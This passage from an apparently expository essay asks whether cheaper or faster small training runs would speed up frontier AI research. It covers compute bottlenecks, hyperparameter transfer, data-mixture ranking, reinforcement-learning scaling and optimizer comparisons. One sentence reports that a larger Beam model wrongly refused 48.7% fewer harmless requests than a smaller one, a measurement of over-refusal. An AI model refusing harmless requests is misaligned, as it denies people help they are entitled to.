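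The objection limits the benefit of more efficient small runs but doesn't remove it. Suppose a lab uses 30 units of compute on small runs and 70 on near-frontier experiments. If the small runs needed half as much compute and the lab didn't add more of them, it could use 85 units on near-frontier experiments and run 21% more of them. If small runs needed no compute, it could run 43% more. This assumes the lab can use the freed compute for near-frontier experiments. Each one needs many chips that can exchange data quickly, so a few spare hours on scattered machines would not be enough.

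Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, because labs may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. He also says that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which left enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If a shortage of these experiments had been holding back progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and he sees no sign that they did.

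One commenter replied that individual labs may have kept running such experiments. If OpenAI now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million, it could still spend $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run. The world would run fewer near-frontier experiments, but a lab that learns mainly from its own would be unaffected. Davidson answered that he thought labs had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute, though he was not confident.

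The historical argument is also weak because either of two other changes could have made up for a shortage of near-frontier experiments. Labs hired many more researchers over the same decade, and growing hardware kept opening up easy improvements, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge. One year of OpenAI's spending also can't show whether the number of experiments it could afford was rising or falling.

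A second commenter made an argument that works better against the original formula than against the near-frontier variant. The compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the amount of research labor had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labor would have become a severe bottleneck and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, which they are not. Davidson found this fairly compelling, but he pointed out that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run has changed far less than its compute, and may even have shrunk a little. Companies would have to keep spending more on compute to hold that number steady, and they have done so.

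Josephson argues that large experiments are important. He and his colleagues reviewed published work on language models and concluded that perhaps 99% of historical efficiency gains came from advances that help little or not at all at small scale. He accepts that labs don't need to do frontier-sized runs constantly, but argues that their "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is large by the standards of a few years ago, and may be just enough to show which ideas will work.

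His evidence for the 99% figure is weak. A commenter pointed out that the group's own experiments used a model with about 165 million parameters and tested only one advance that the group classed as dependent on scale. That advance, multi-query attention, mainly makes models cheaper to use, which the experiments did not measure. The commenter also estimated that the original papers on the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention relied on runs of roughly 10^19 operations, about ten million times smaller than a frontier run. Researchers could apparently discover these ideas with small runs, though they may have needed larger ones to refine them.

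Josephson's point about mid-sized experiments is more convincing. If a lab learns most from runs on a hundred chips, a technique has to keep its advantage at that size to save the lab much.

### Two conflicting estimates from company data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers. They estimated staff numbers, wages, research compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, companies will buy a lot more compute per researcher if it can easily replace people, but the ratio won't change much if both are necessary.

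Whitfill and Wu used the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), to measure how easily inputs can replace each other. A value above 1 means that they can do so fairly easily, and a value below 1 means that they are complements. At 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions. For compute and labor, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, they got −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is close enough to 0 to suggest that labor and near-frontier experiments are strong complements.

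The estimates conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, arithmetic operations became much cheaper, wages changed little, and companies bought far more compute per researcher, which suggests that they were replacing labor with compute. But frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment at a given fraction of their size became more expensive, and companies kept paying for such experiments instead of relying on staff alone. This suggests that companies can't do without either labor or compute. Which interpretation is right depends on whether researchers need larger experiments as frontier models grow, and the spending data don't show whether they do.

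The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research compute for most companies and years, so they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, as reported in the press, to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this comes close to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, which is one of the points in dispute. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research. They prefer the near-frontier version and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck, but say the evidence did not change their minds much.

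For small-model efficiency, an even greater limitation is that neither estimate measures how well small experiments can replace large ones. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version allows for such replacement. If a lab can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the size, the compute for one frontier-sized experiment is enough for a thousand useful ones. But they treat this ability to extrapolate as fixed, and how strong it is doesn't affect their estimate of σ. A lab that could extrapolate that well would gain a lot from cheaper small runs even if near-frontier experiments and labor were perfect complements.

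Later work has not resolved the conflict. The September 2026 version of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their earlier findings inconclusive and says it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, discuss it in a note published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI capabilities. They list a shortage of experiments among several possible bottlenecks and say the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming. They call their choice of numbers for the model "very loose".

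Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare how much progress they make. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would give a better estimate of e than any available. The answers would not separate small experiments from large ones, but a lab could easily add a question about what managers would do if all runs below a certain size were free.

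### Shorter waits

Cheaper runs often finish sooner, and a lab may value the time saved more than the compute saved. However, if engineers fit two small runs onto a chip that previously handled one, each run costs less but may take just as long. Spreading a run over more chips finishes it sooner but usually costs more.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at an AI company. Each research team does one small training run a week, and between these runs its members test and debug their code on even smaller ones. The most promising ideas move on to larger runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that most of the company's compute goes into one big training run, which doesn't fit the spending figures for OpenAI. But their description of the work shows why small runs could matter more than their share of compute suggests, since researchers may spend much of their week waiting for runs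 that use 1% of the company's chips.

Hugging Face's standard ablation for SmolLM3 took about a day and a half. If a researcher spends another day and a half writing code and studying the results before starting the next experiment, one cycle takes three days. Halving the run time would shorten the cycle to two and a quarter days, and the researcher could complete a third more cycles in a year. If AI systems cut the coding and analysis to a quarter of a day, halving the run time would shorten the cycle from one and three-quarter days to one, which would allow 75% more cycles.

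These gains don't depend on s, so they could be substantial even at a lab that spends almost nothing on small runs. In practice, they would be smaller than in the example, because researchers work on other things during a run and teams take turns using the chips. Faster runs help most when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, as when tracking down a bug or gradually refining an idea. They help much less when a researcher can plan twenty experiments in advance and start them all at once.

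A frontier lab can also finish a small run sooner by using more chips, but only up to a point, because training steps must happen one after another and each has a limited amount of work to divide among the chips. An optimizer that needs half as many steps, or software that completes each step in half the time, can halve the wait even when more chips would no longer help.

Davidson considers a scenario in which experiments have to follow one another and nobody can shorten them beyond a certain point. The number of experiments a lab can run in a day would then limit progress, and neither more compute nor more researchers would help much. He doesn't think this would stop progress from accelerating, partly because no other science has reached a point where more research effort was useless, but he expects the problem to arise to some extent. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly expect that AI systems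 that made the coding part of research about 100 times faster would make research as a whole only about 5 times faster, partly because researchers would still be waiting for their experiments to finish.

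## Experiments on whether small runs predict large ones

A lab gains from cheaper or faster small runs only if the option that performs best in them would also perform best in a large run. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for hyperparameters and training data. They know much less about whether it holds for reasoning skills and reinforcement learning, partly because small models often can't do the tasks at all.

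### Learning rates and other settings

Developers used to guess the settings for a large model from those that worked in small ones, but this often failed. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) explained why and proposed a remedy. They trained simple image classifiers whose width, the number of units in a layer, ranged from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest one.

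A tiny network shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input x by n weights, U₁ to Uₙ, and then combines the n results using n more weights, V₁ to Vₙ:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ)x

Under the usual scheme, at width n, the U weights start with a typical size of 1 and the V weights with a typical size of 1/√n. Their signs are random, so their products mostly cancel, and the sum of the products has a typical size of about 1 at any width. The first training step adds a multiple of each U weight to the matching V weight, and vice versa. If that multiple is θ, which grows with the learning rate, the output gains the term θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²)x. The squares are never negative, so they add up to about n instead of cancelling. The same learning rate therefore changes the output 32 times as much at a width of 8,192 as at 256.

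Different layers need different corrections, so lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues' method, maximal update parametrization (μP), scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate separately. In the example, the V weights start with a typical size of 1/n. Their learning rate is divided by n, and the learning rate for the U weights is multiplied by n. The troublesome term becomes θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²)x/n, which is about θx at any width. With these corrections, the best learning rate for an image classifier of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

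A developer who uses μP can tune a narrow version of a model and copy the settings to the full version. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The large model trained with these settings beat the published figures for that version, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. On the same amount of text, one run of the small model takes about 0.6% as much compute as one run of the large model, so 7% is enough for about a dozen full-length runs or many more short ones. The copied settings were better than an older baseline, but even better ones may have existed.

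The method did not cover settings meant to stop a model from memorizing its data, such as dropout and weight decay. Yang and colleagues had a theoretical justification for transfer across widths, but relied on experiments alone for depth, batch size and training length. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extended the approach to depth and batch size and found that the best settings do not carry over to longer training unless developers adjust them. This matters because a final run uses far more text than any of the tests before it.

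Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, handled training length separately when they set the learning rate for a mixture-of-experts model at the Korean company Kakao, with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. They first checked that μP still works when the number of experts grows with the width by training four models, with 0.3 to 3.6 billion active parameters, at nine learning rates each. The same rate was best at every size.

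They then trained five small models at different learning rates. Every 10 billion tokens, they saved an average of each model's recent weights, so a single run showed how its learning rate performed at many training lengths. For each length, they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then fitted a line to these best rates on a logarithmic scale and extended it to 10 trillion tokens.

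The final run used about 98 times as much compute as the five small runs together. The search would have used nearly five times as much compute if it had also included wider models. Kim and colleagues take the large model's stable training and its evaluation results as confirmation that the method works. They would have had to train the large model several times to find out whether the chosen rate was the best.

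Reflection AI used a formula instead of μP for its Beam model:

learning rate = constant × N^(−α) × D^(−0.32) × B^0.5

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and B the batch size. Reflection's engineers took the last two exponents from earlier research and fitted the constant and α to sweeps on the smaller runs in their ladder. According to the formula, a run with ten times as many tokens needs about half the learning rate. They also noticed that the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, together determine how far each step turns the weights. So they varied the two together and tested six combinations per model size instead of 36.

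Tuning now takes little compute compared with the final run. Yang and colleagues used as much compute to tune a 350-million-parameter model as to pretrain it once. For their 6.7-billion-parameter model, tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining, and for Kakao's model it took about 1%. If Kakao's small runs had needed half the compute, Kakao would have saved about half a percent of the final run's compute. An optimizer that works only at small scale might not have helped at all, because the best learning rate depends on the optimizer, and a lab needs the rate for the one it will use in the final run.

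Some settings unrelated to training speed also carry over from small models to large ones. Developers sometimes merge several specialized versions of a model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) looked for good averaging weights on small models and tried the same weights on larger ones. The rank correlation was 0.90 between language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and it ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 for image models. The small image models with the lowest and highest correlations were in the same size class, but the one that reached 0.84 divided images into patches nearly the same size as the large model's, while the one at 0.58 used patches about twice as wide. A small model apparently has to resemble the large one in more than its training data to predict which weights will work well.

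### Ranking training data

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely train small models to decide which text to use. A lab may have dozens of sources and many ways to combine them, so it has many more options to compare than when it chooses a learning rate.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method Ai2 used to mix the data for Olmo 3. The method is to train small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and use the formula to find a better mixture. To find out how small the models could be, they trained models with 1, 15, 30 and 60 million parameters and compared them with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. The mixtures varied the shares of 24 topics in a collection of web text. They judged each model by how well it predicted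 the correct answers to 52 sets of test questions.

For models with at least 15 million parameters, the rank correlation with the 1-billion-parameter models was above 0.89. For models with 1 million parameters, the size recommended for an earlier method, RegMix, it was 0.73. If the results follow a bell curve, two mixtures rank in the same order at the small and large sizes about 86% of the time when the correlation is 0.89, and about 77% of the time when it is 0.73.

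Chen and colleagues settled on 30-million-parameter models and three runs per topic plus three more, or 75 runs for 24 topics. They used the same number of tokens per parameter at each size, so one such run takes about a thousandth of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, and all 75 together take about 7%. In a later test with 64 groups of data, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture they found needed a third as many steps to match the performance of one trained on each group in proportion to its size. The correlations were measured only up to 1 billion parameters, well short of the size of the Olmo 3 models.

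Another Ai2 project, *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025), compared 25 collections of training data that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. The team trained models of various sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on each collection, using three random seeds. Ranking the collections with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for the 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8. None of the eight methods they tested for extrapolating from several model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size.

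Both projects generally trained on every data option with the same settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* argues that researchers should instead compare the best model each option can give after tuning, because a lab will later tune the settings for whichever data it chooses. The paper trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and another on a version of DCLM with fewer near-duplicates. DCLM produced the better model at one learning rate, but the version with fewer near-duplicates did so at a slightly higher one. Practitioners commonly use both rates.

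A simplified calculation suggests how this can happen. Let g be the direction in which the training data pushes the model's weights, g_val the direction that would most improve its performance on the validation text, and H the curvature of the validation loss. After one step with learning rate η, the validation loss changes by approximately

−η(g_val · g) + (η²/2)(gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well the training data matches the validation text, and the second is a penalty for overshooting. Doubling the learning rate η doubles the first term but quadruples the second. As an invented example, suppose one dataset lowers the loss by η − 0.8η² and another lowers it by 0.8η − 0.2η². At η = 0.1, the first dataset is better, lowering the loss by 0.092 compared with 0.078. At η = 0.5, the second dataset is better, lowering it by 0.35 compared with 0.30.

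The remedy is a learning rate low enough that the second term hardly matters. The researchers ranked 23 data recipes using a 125-million-parameter model and compared the ranking with that of 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe. The rankings differed greatly when the small model used the usual learning rate, but the rank correlation rose above 0.95 when its rate was at least 30 times lower. They also proved, for a simplified kind of network, that a sufficiently low learning rate preserves the order of the datasets as the network gets wider.

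A model trained this way learns very little, which is fine as long as the ranking is right. A lab that trained its small models this way would probably have little use for an optimizer that makes them learn faster at normal learning rates, but it would still benefit from software that runs the same training steps faster.

### Where the best choice changes with size

A small run can rank options correctly at its own size and still mislead, because the best option is sometimes different for larger models. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of three sizes on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The extra parameters did not help both subjects in the same proportion. Going from the small model to the large one reduced the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much as going from the small model to the medium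 one. For mathematics, the ratio was 2.4.

They propose a formula in which the loss on each kind of text depends on both its share of the mixture and the size of the model. In the simplest case, with two sources that each cover one kind of text, it becomes

L = C + K₁/(r^a × M^b₁) + K₂/((1 − r)^a × M^b₂)

Here r is the first source's share, M is the model size, and the other letters are constants. Setting the slope with respect to r to zero gives the best mixture:

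r/(1 − r) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/(1+a)) × M^((b₂ − b₁)/(1+a))

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the best mixture doesn't depend on model size, so a small run finds the right mixture for a large one. Otherwise, the best mixture for a larger model contains more of the source whose loss falls more slowly with size. For example, if a = 0.5 and b₁ and b₂ differ by 0.1 (values chosen for illustration), and the best mixture for one model is 50–50, the best mixture for a model a thousand times as large is about 61–39.

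To test the full formula, Li, Gu and Zhang fitted it to models with up to 150 million active parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 1.2 billion. The large model scored up to 3% better on benchmarks than with earlier methods, and the search used half as much compute. Their predictions were most accurate when they did most of their runs at the smallest and largest sizes their compute allowed, with few in between. A technique that saved compute only on the smallest runs would not reduce the compute needed for the largest ones, which use the most per run.

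Reflection's engineers found that the best amount of web text to keep changed as their test runs got larger. They sorted English web text into 20 tiers by quality and tested how many to keep. Keeping fewer tiers gives the model better text but makes it read the same text more often. Keeping the top three tiers worked best in the smallest runs in this test, and keeping the top six worked best in the largest. Beam's final run was much longer than any of the tests, so they kept nine tiers, or 45% of the web text, instead of the 15% that worked best in the smallest runs.

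They had no experiment showing that nine tiers was right, but they had tested several sizes and could see whether the best number was rising or falling. With the number of tiers fixed, they also compared ways of repeating the best text more often. The most efficient one used about 10% less compute than repeating all of it equally.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, claim that data searches based on tiny models often fail for mathematics and code, because a small model can't do what the large one can. Their own measurements show something different. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 96 mixtures for 50 billion tokens each, then checked how well much shorter runs, apparently of the same model, predicted the ranking:

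| Tokens per short run | General benchmarks | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The short runs predicted mathematics best and general benchmarks worst. A likely reason is that the choice of mixture hardly affected the general scores. Three mixtures reported by Li, Zhao and colleagues scored 58.1 to 59.0 on general benchmarks and 9.6 to 14.8 on mathematics. When mixtures score nearly the same, random variation can easily change their ranking, though choosing the wrong one then makes little difference. These results don't refute the claim about tiny models, because they come from short runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while the claim concerns full runs of models with a few million parameters.

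The short runs predicted the order of the mixtures on mathematics well, even though after 2 billion tokens the models scored only 57% as high as the fully trained ones. But when Li, Zhao and colleagues looked at just the best quarter of the mixtures, the average correlation across the three subjects fell from 0.53 to 0.20 for the shortest runs and from 0.82 to 0.57 for the longest. Labs care most about this part of the ranking because they want to find the best mixture.

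In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) used a 70-million-parameter model to plan the further training of a 12-billion-parameter model on simple reading tasks. In one comparison, they used RegMix to search for the best fixed mixture of training data. A more extensive search improved the chosen mixture for the small model but not consistently for the large one. This comparison had only three pairs of runs.

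The order in which the small model had needed to practice its skills carried over better. Following that order, the large model reached the required level in all eight runs and needed about 38% fewer tokens than with equal shares, including the small run's tokens. But the eight comparison runs with equal shares used only about 825,000 tokens in total, so the results may not apply to pretraining. They still illustrate a risk in the argument that cheaper small runs help frontier labs. If a lab uses its savings to test more options on small models, it may choose one that suits only small models.

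Some researchers avoid most of the runs needed to search for a good data mixture by merging models. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained one model on each of seven datasets, then averaged the models' parameters in different proportions to imitate different mixtures. This ranked the mixtures as accurately as short runs did, with about 210 billion tokens of training instead of 1,344 billion. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used the same idea for mid-training in *MergeMix*. They trained four specialized models on 5 billion tokens each. Testing ten mixtures in the usual way would have taken 200 billion tokens each, a hundred times as much in total. In a test with mathematics and code, the ranking of the merged models correlated above 0.9 with the ranking of models trained on the real mixtures. Labs that adopt this method will do fewer small runs from scratch, so making those runs cheaper will save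 them less.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

A model that fails every hard mathematics problem scores zero whatever its training data, so its accuracy can't help a lab choose between datasets. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) introduces rBridge, a method that measures how well a small model predicts worked solutions written by a frontier model, giving more weight to the parts that matter most for the task. Using models of up to 1 billion parameters, the researchers could predict how larger models, of up to 32 billion, would perform on six reasoning benchmarks. The method ranked datasets with less than a hundredth of the compute that the best earlier method needed.

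Li, Gu and Zhang also estimate benchmark scores from a model's prediction error, or loss. They measure loss on more than 200 sets of text and fit an S-shaped curve that converts these losses into an accuracy for each of 14 benchmarks. A small improvement in loss can therefore barely change a weak model's accuracy but greatly raise that of a model on the steep part of the curve. Both methods predict what a model can do after pretraining or mid-training, but not how much it will improve through reinforcement learning.

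The most detailed study of that question is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for which the researchers used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They describe a model's success rate R after an amount of reinforcement learning compute C with another S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling that training approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total improvement, and B determines how steep the curve is. The researchers found that some training choices change the ceiling, while many others mainly change how quickly the model approaches it. They predicted the results of a 100,000 chip-hour run by fitting the curve to the early part of that run.

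A short test that compares only success rates can pick the wrong recipe. Suppose two recipes start at 20% and both have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 1,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% but needs 3,000 chip-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 chip-hours, the first recipe leads 40% to 32.5%. After 30,000, the second leads about 65% to 59%. A researcher who fits the whole curve might notice this, but only if the test runs long enough for the curves to bend.

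This method predicts the results of long runs from short runs of the same model, rather than a large model's results from a small one's, so research on small-model efficiency can contribute less to it. Most of the work used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is too large for many small-scale techniques to help.

Large reinforcement learning runs can still go beyond what such a curve shows, as Beam's did. Its scores kept rising as Reflection AI added compute, with no sign of leveling off, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. Model size also mattered. With the same safety training, a 501-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests than a 100-billion-parameter one. Using the smaller model's results to predict the larger model's would have given about twice as many wrong refusals as Reflection found, and training even the smaller model was far too large to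 count as a small run.

Reflection's engineers judged their recipes both by pretraining loss and by how their changes affected later stages of training, which they checked using each new baseline on the ladder. For mid-training, they tested each new data source by training smaller models on half new data and half data from the previous large run's mixture. This let them catch sources that interfered with skills the model already had.

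### Which questions small runs can answer

Nobody has published rank correlations for frontier models, because researchers would have to train dozens of them to calculate one. The studies that compare models of different sizes stop far below that:

| Study | Choice | Small model | Larger model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mix of web topics | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.73 |
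| Chen and colleagues | Mix of web topics | 15 million or more | 1 billion | above 0.89 |
| *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* | Data recipe, very low learning rate | 125 million | 1 billion | above 0.95 |
| Huang and colleagues | Averaging weights for merging | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 0.90 |

Training each 1-billion-parameter model in *Olmix* took about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of a frontier run of 10^26. Labs therefore have to assume that a ranking that holds between two small sizes will also hold across a much larger gap. Beam's final loss matched a projection from smaller models, which is somewhat reassuring. The match shows that the chosen recipe behaved as expected, but not that every option Reflection rejected would have done worse at full size.

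A rough calculation can compare the benefit of more accurate small runs with the benefit of testing more options. If the results of small and large runs follow bell curves with correlation ρ, picking the best of n options in small runs gives an average gain of ρ × E(n), where E(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws typically lies above the mean. E(n) is about 2.51 for 100 options and 2.75 for 200, so doubling the options from 100 to 200 increases the gain by about 10%. Raising the correlation from 0.73 to 0.89, as Chen and colleagues did by moving from 1 million to 15 million parameters, increases it by about 22%. The calculation probably overstates both improvements, because small runs are less reliable for the best options than for the rest.

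It also suggests that a lab could use a more efficient technique to train larger models in its tests instead of running more tests. If the technique halves the compute each run needs, the lab can run the same number of tests with models about 40% larger. This may be more useful than extra tests where small runs are unreliable, but larger models would add little where the correlation is already above 0.9.

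Small runs are most trustworthy when researchers know how the answer changes with model size, as they do for the learning rate, or when the options differ a lot, as mixtures of web topics do. For choices such as how much text to keep and how often to repeat it, a lab needs to test several sizes to see how the best choice changes. Small runs are least useful for problems that appear only in large models. For example, Reflection found that a mixture-of-experts model's assignment of tokens to experts can become unstable at large scale, particularly late in training.

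The smallest useful model size also depends on how large an improvement researchers expect. Ai2 got reliable rankings from models with 15 million parameters, far below the smallest size that gave Reflection a useful signal. These findings are compatible, because Ai2 was comparing very different mixtures, while Reflection wanted to detect small savings from any kind of change. A technique that stopped working at 100 million parameters could therefore still reduce the compute needed for Ai2's mixture search, although that search already uses only 7% as much compute as a single 1-billion-parameter run.

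## Experiments on techniques whose gains change with scale

The argument that cheaper small runs help frontier labs doesn't depend on techniques that work only at small scale, but the help from such techniques would be the easiest to overlook. It isn't obvious that they exist. The largest efficiency gains in language models so far grew with scale. Some newer optimizers seem to help small models most, though researchers disagree about whether better settings would remove the difference. Even a technique whose gains clearly shrink with scale is useful in small runs only if it doesn't change which data or design performs best.

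### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured each gain at a loss of 5.3. The individual gains were small. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW made it 1.67 times as efficient. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it.

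The gains also overlapped. If they are multiplied together with the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer, a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33 based on curves fitted to models of several sizes, or 2.7 based on individual training curves. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one part from a modern recipe does more damage than removing it along with the parts that work with it. A component's measured value in an ablation therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

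It also depends on the target loss. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted this curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−b)

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent b was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Solving each equation for C and dividing the LSTM's compute by the transformer's gives a gain proportional to (L − 1.9)^(−4.2), since 1/0.067 − 1/0.093 is about 4.2. When the target loss falls from 5.3 to 4.4, L − 1.9 falls from 3.4 to 2.5 and the gain grows 3.6-fold, which is the earlier rise from 7.9 to 29 times.

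Another gain that grows with scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Kaplan scaling, published in 2020, put most extra compute into larger models. The later rule, Chinchilla scaling, increases model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling, assuming that it is correct. The gain is about 1.1 at 10^18 operations, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.4 at 10^22, so a lab that compared the two rules at 10^18 operations would have seen hardly any difference. Kaplan scaling was extrapolated from small models, and later researchers attributed its error partly to the small size of those models.

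Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most other gains looked scale-invariant, with f about the same at every size. AdamW's advantage over plain gradient descent, for example, hardly changed. None of the gains they tested clearly shrank as models grew, but their models had at most 29 million parameters, so they could not have seen a gain that disappears at a billion.

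### Optimizers whose gains may shrink

Optimizers are the best candidates for techniques that help only at small scale. AdamW adjusts the size of each parameter's update separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Kron treat a layer's weights as a matrix and adjust the whole update together. Muon, for instance, makes the update about equally strong in every direction. Several teams had reported that new optimizers trained models twice as fast as AdamW, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that poor settings for AdamW explained much of the difference. Changing only the learning rate in a recipe taken from GPT-3 let AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast.

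To compare AdamW fairly with ten alternatives, the researchers tuned the optimizers in stages:

- They changed one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length.
- They identified the settings whose best value changed across those six combinations and tuned only these for six more.
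- They fitted a formula to the results and used it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size found nothing more than 0.003 better.

Speed-up here means the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used. The best speed-up, 1.4 times, was at 130 million parameters. Speed-ups shrank as models grew, but at a given size they increased with the amount of text. Muon did best with up to 80 tokens per parameter, and SOAP and Kron overtook it at 160. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did not score higher on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, which would make it a technique that helps only at small scale.

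Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This required adjusting the learning rate with μP and reducing the weight decay in proportion to the model's width. When they kept both settings constant, the gain quickly vanished. When they scaled both settings in a way that works for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

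Weight decay may explain part of the disagreement. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* retuned AdamW's weight decay as models grew but kept Muon's fixed, because one value had come within 0.0064 of the best loss in every early test. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed value does more harm in wider models.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also points to weight decay. It introduces Hyperball, which replaces weight decay by rescaling each weight matrix to its original overall size after each step, so the learning rate alone determines how far the weights turn. With Hyperball, Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 1.1 times without it, and the gain grew with longer training. In one comparison at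 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that Muon's gain over AdamW stayed nearly constant as compute increased. Loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for both optimizers, and AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach one target loss.

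| Study | Largest models | Muon's gain over AdamW | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 1.2 billion | 1.4 falling to 1.1 | Shrinks |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | About 1.4 | Steady |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | Under 1 billion active | 1.55 | Steady |
| Wen and colleagues, with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 | Speed-up measured at one size |

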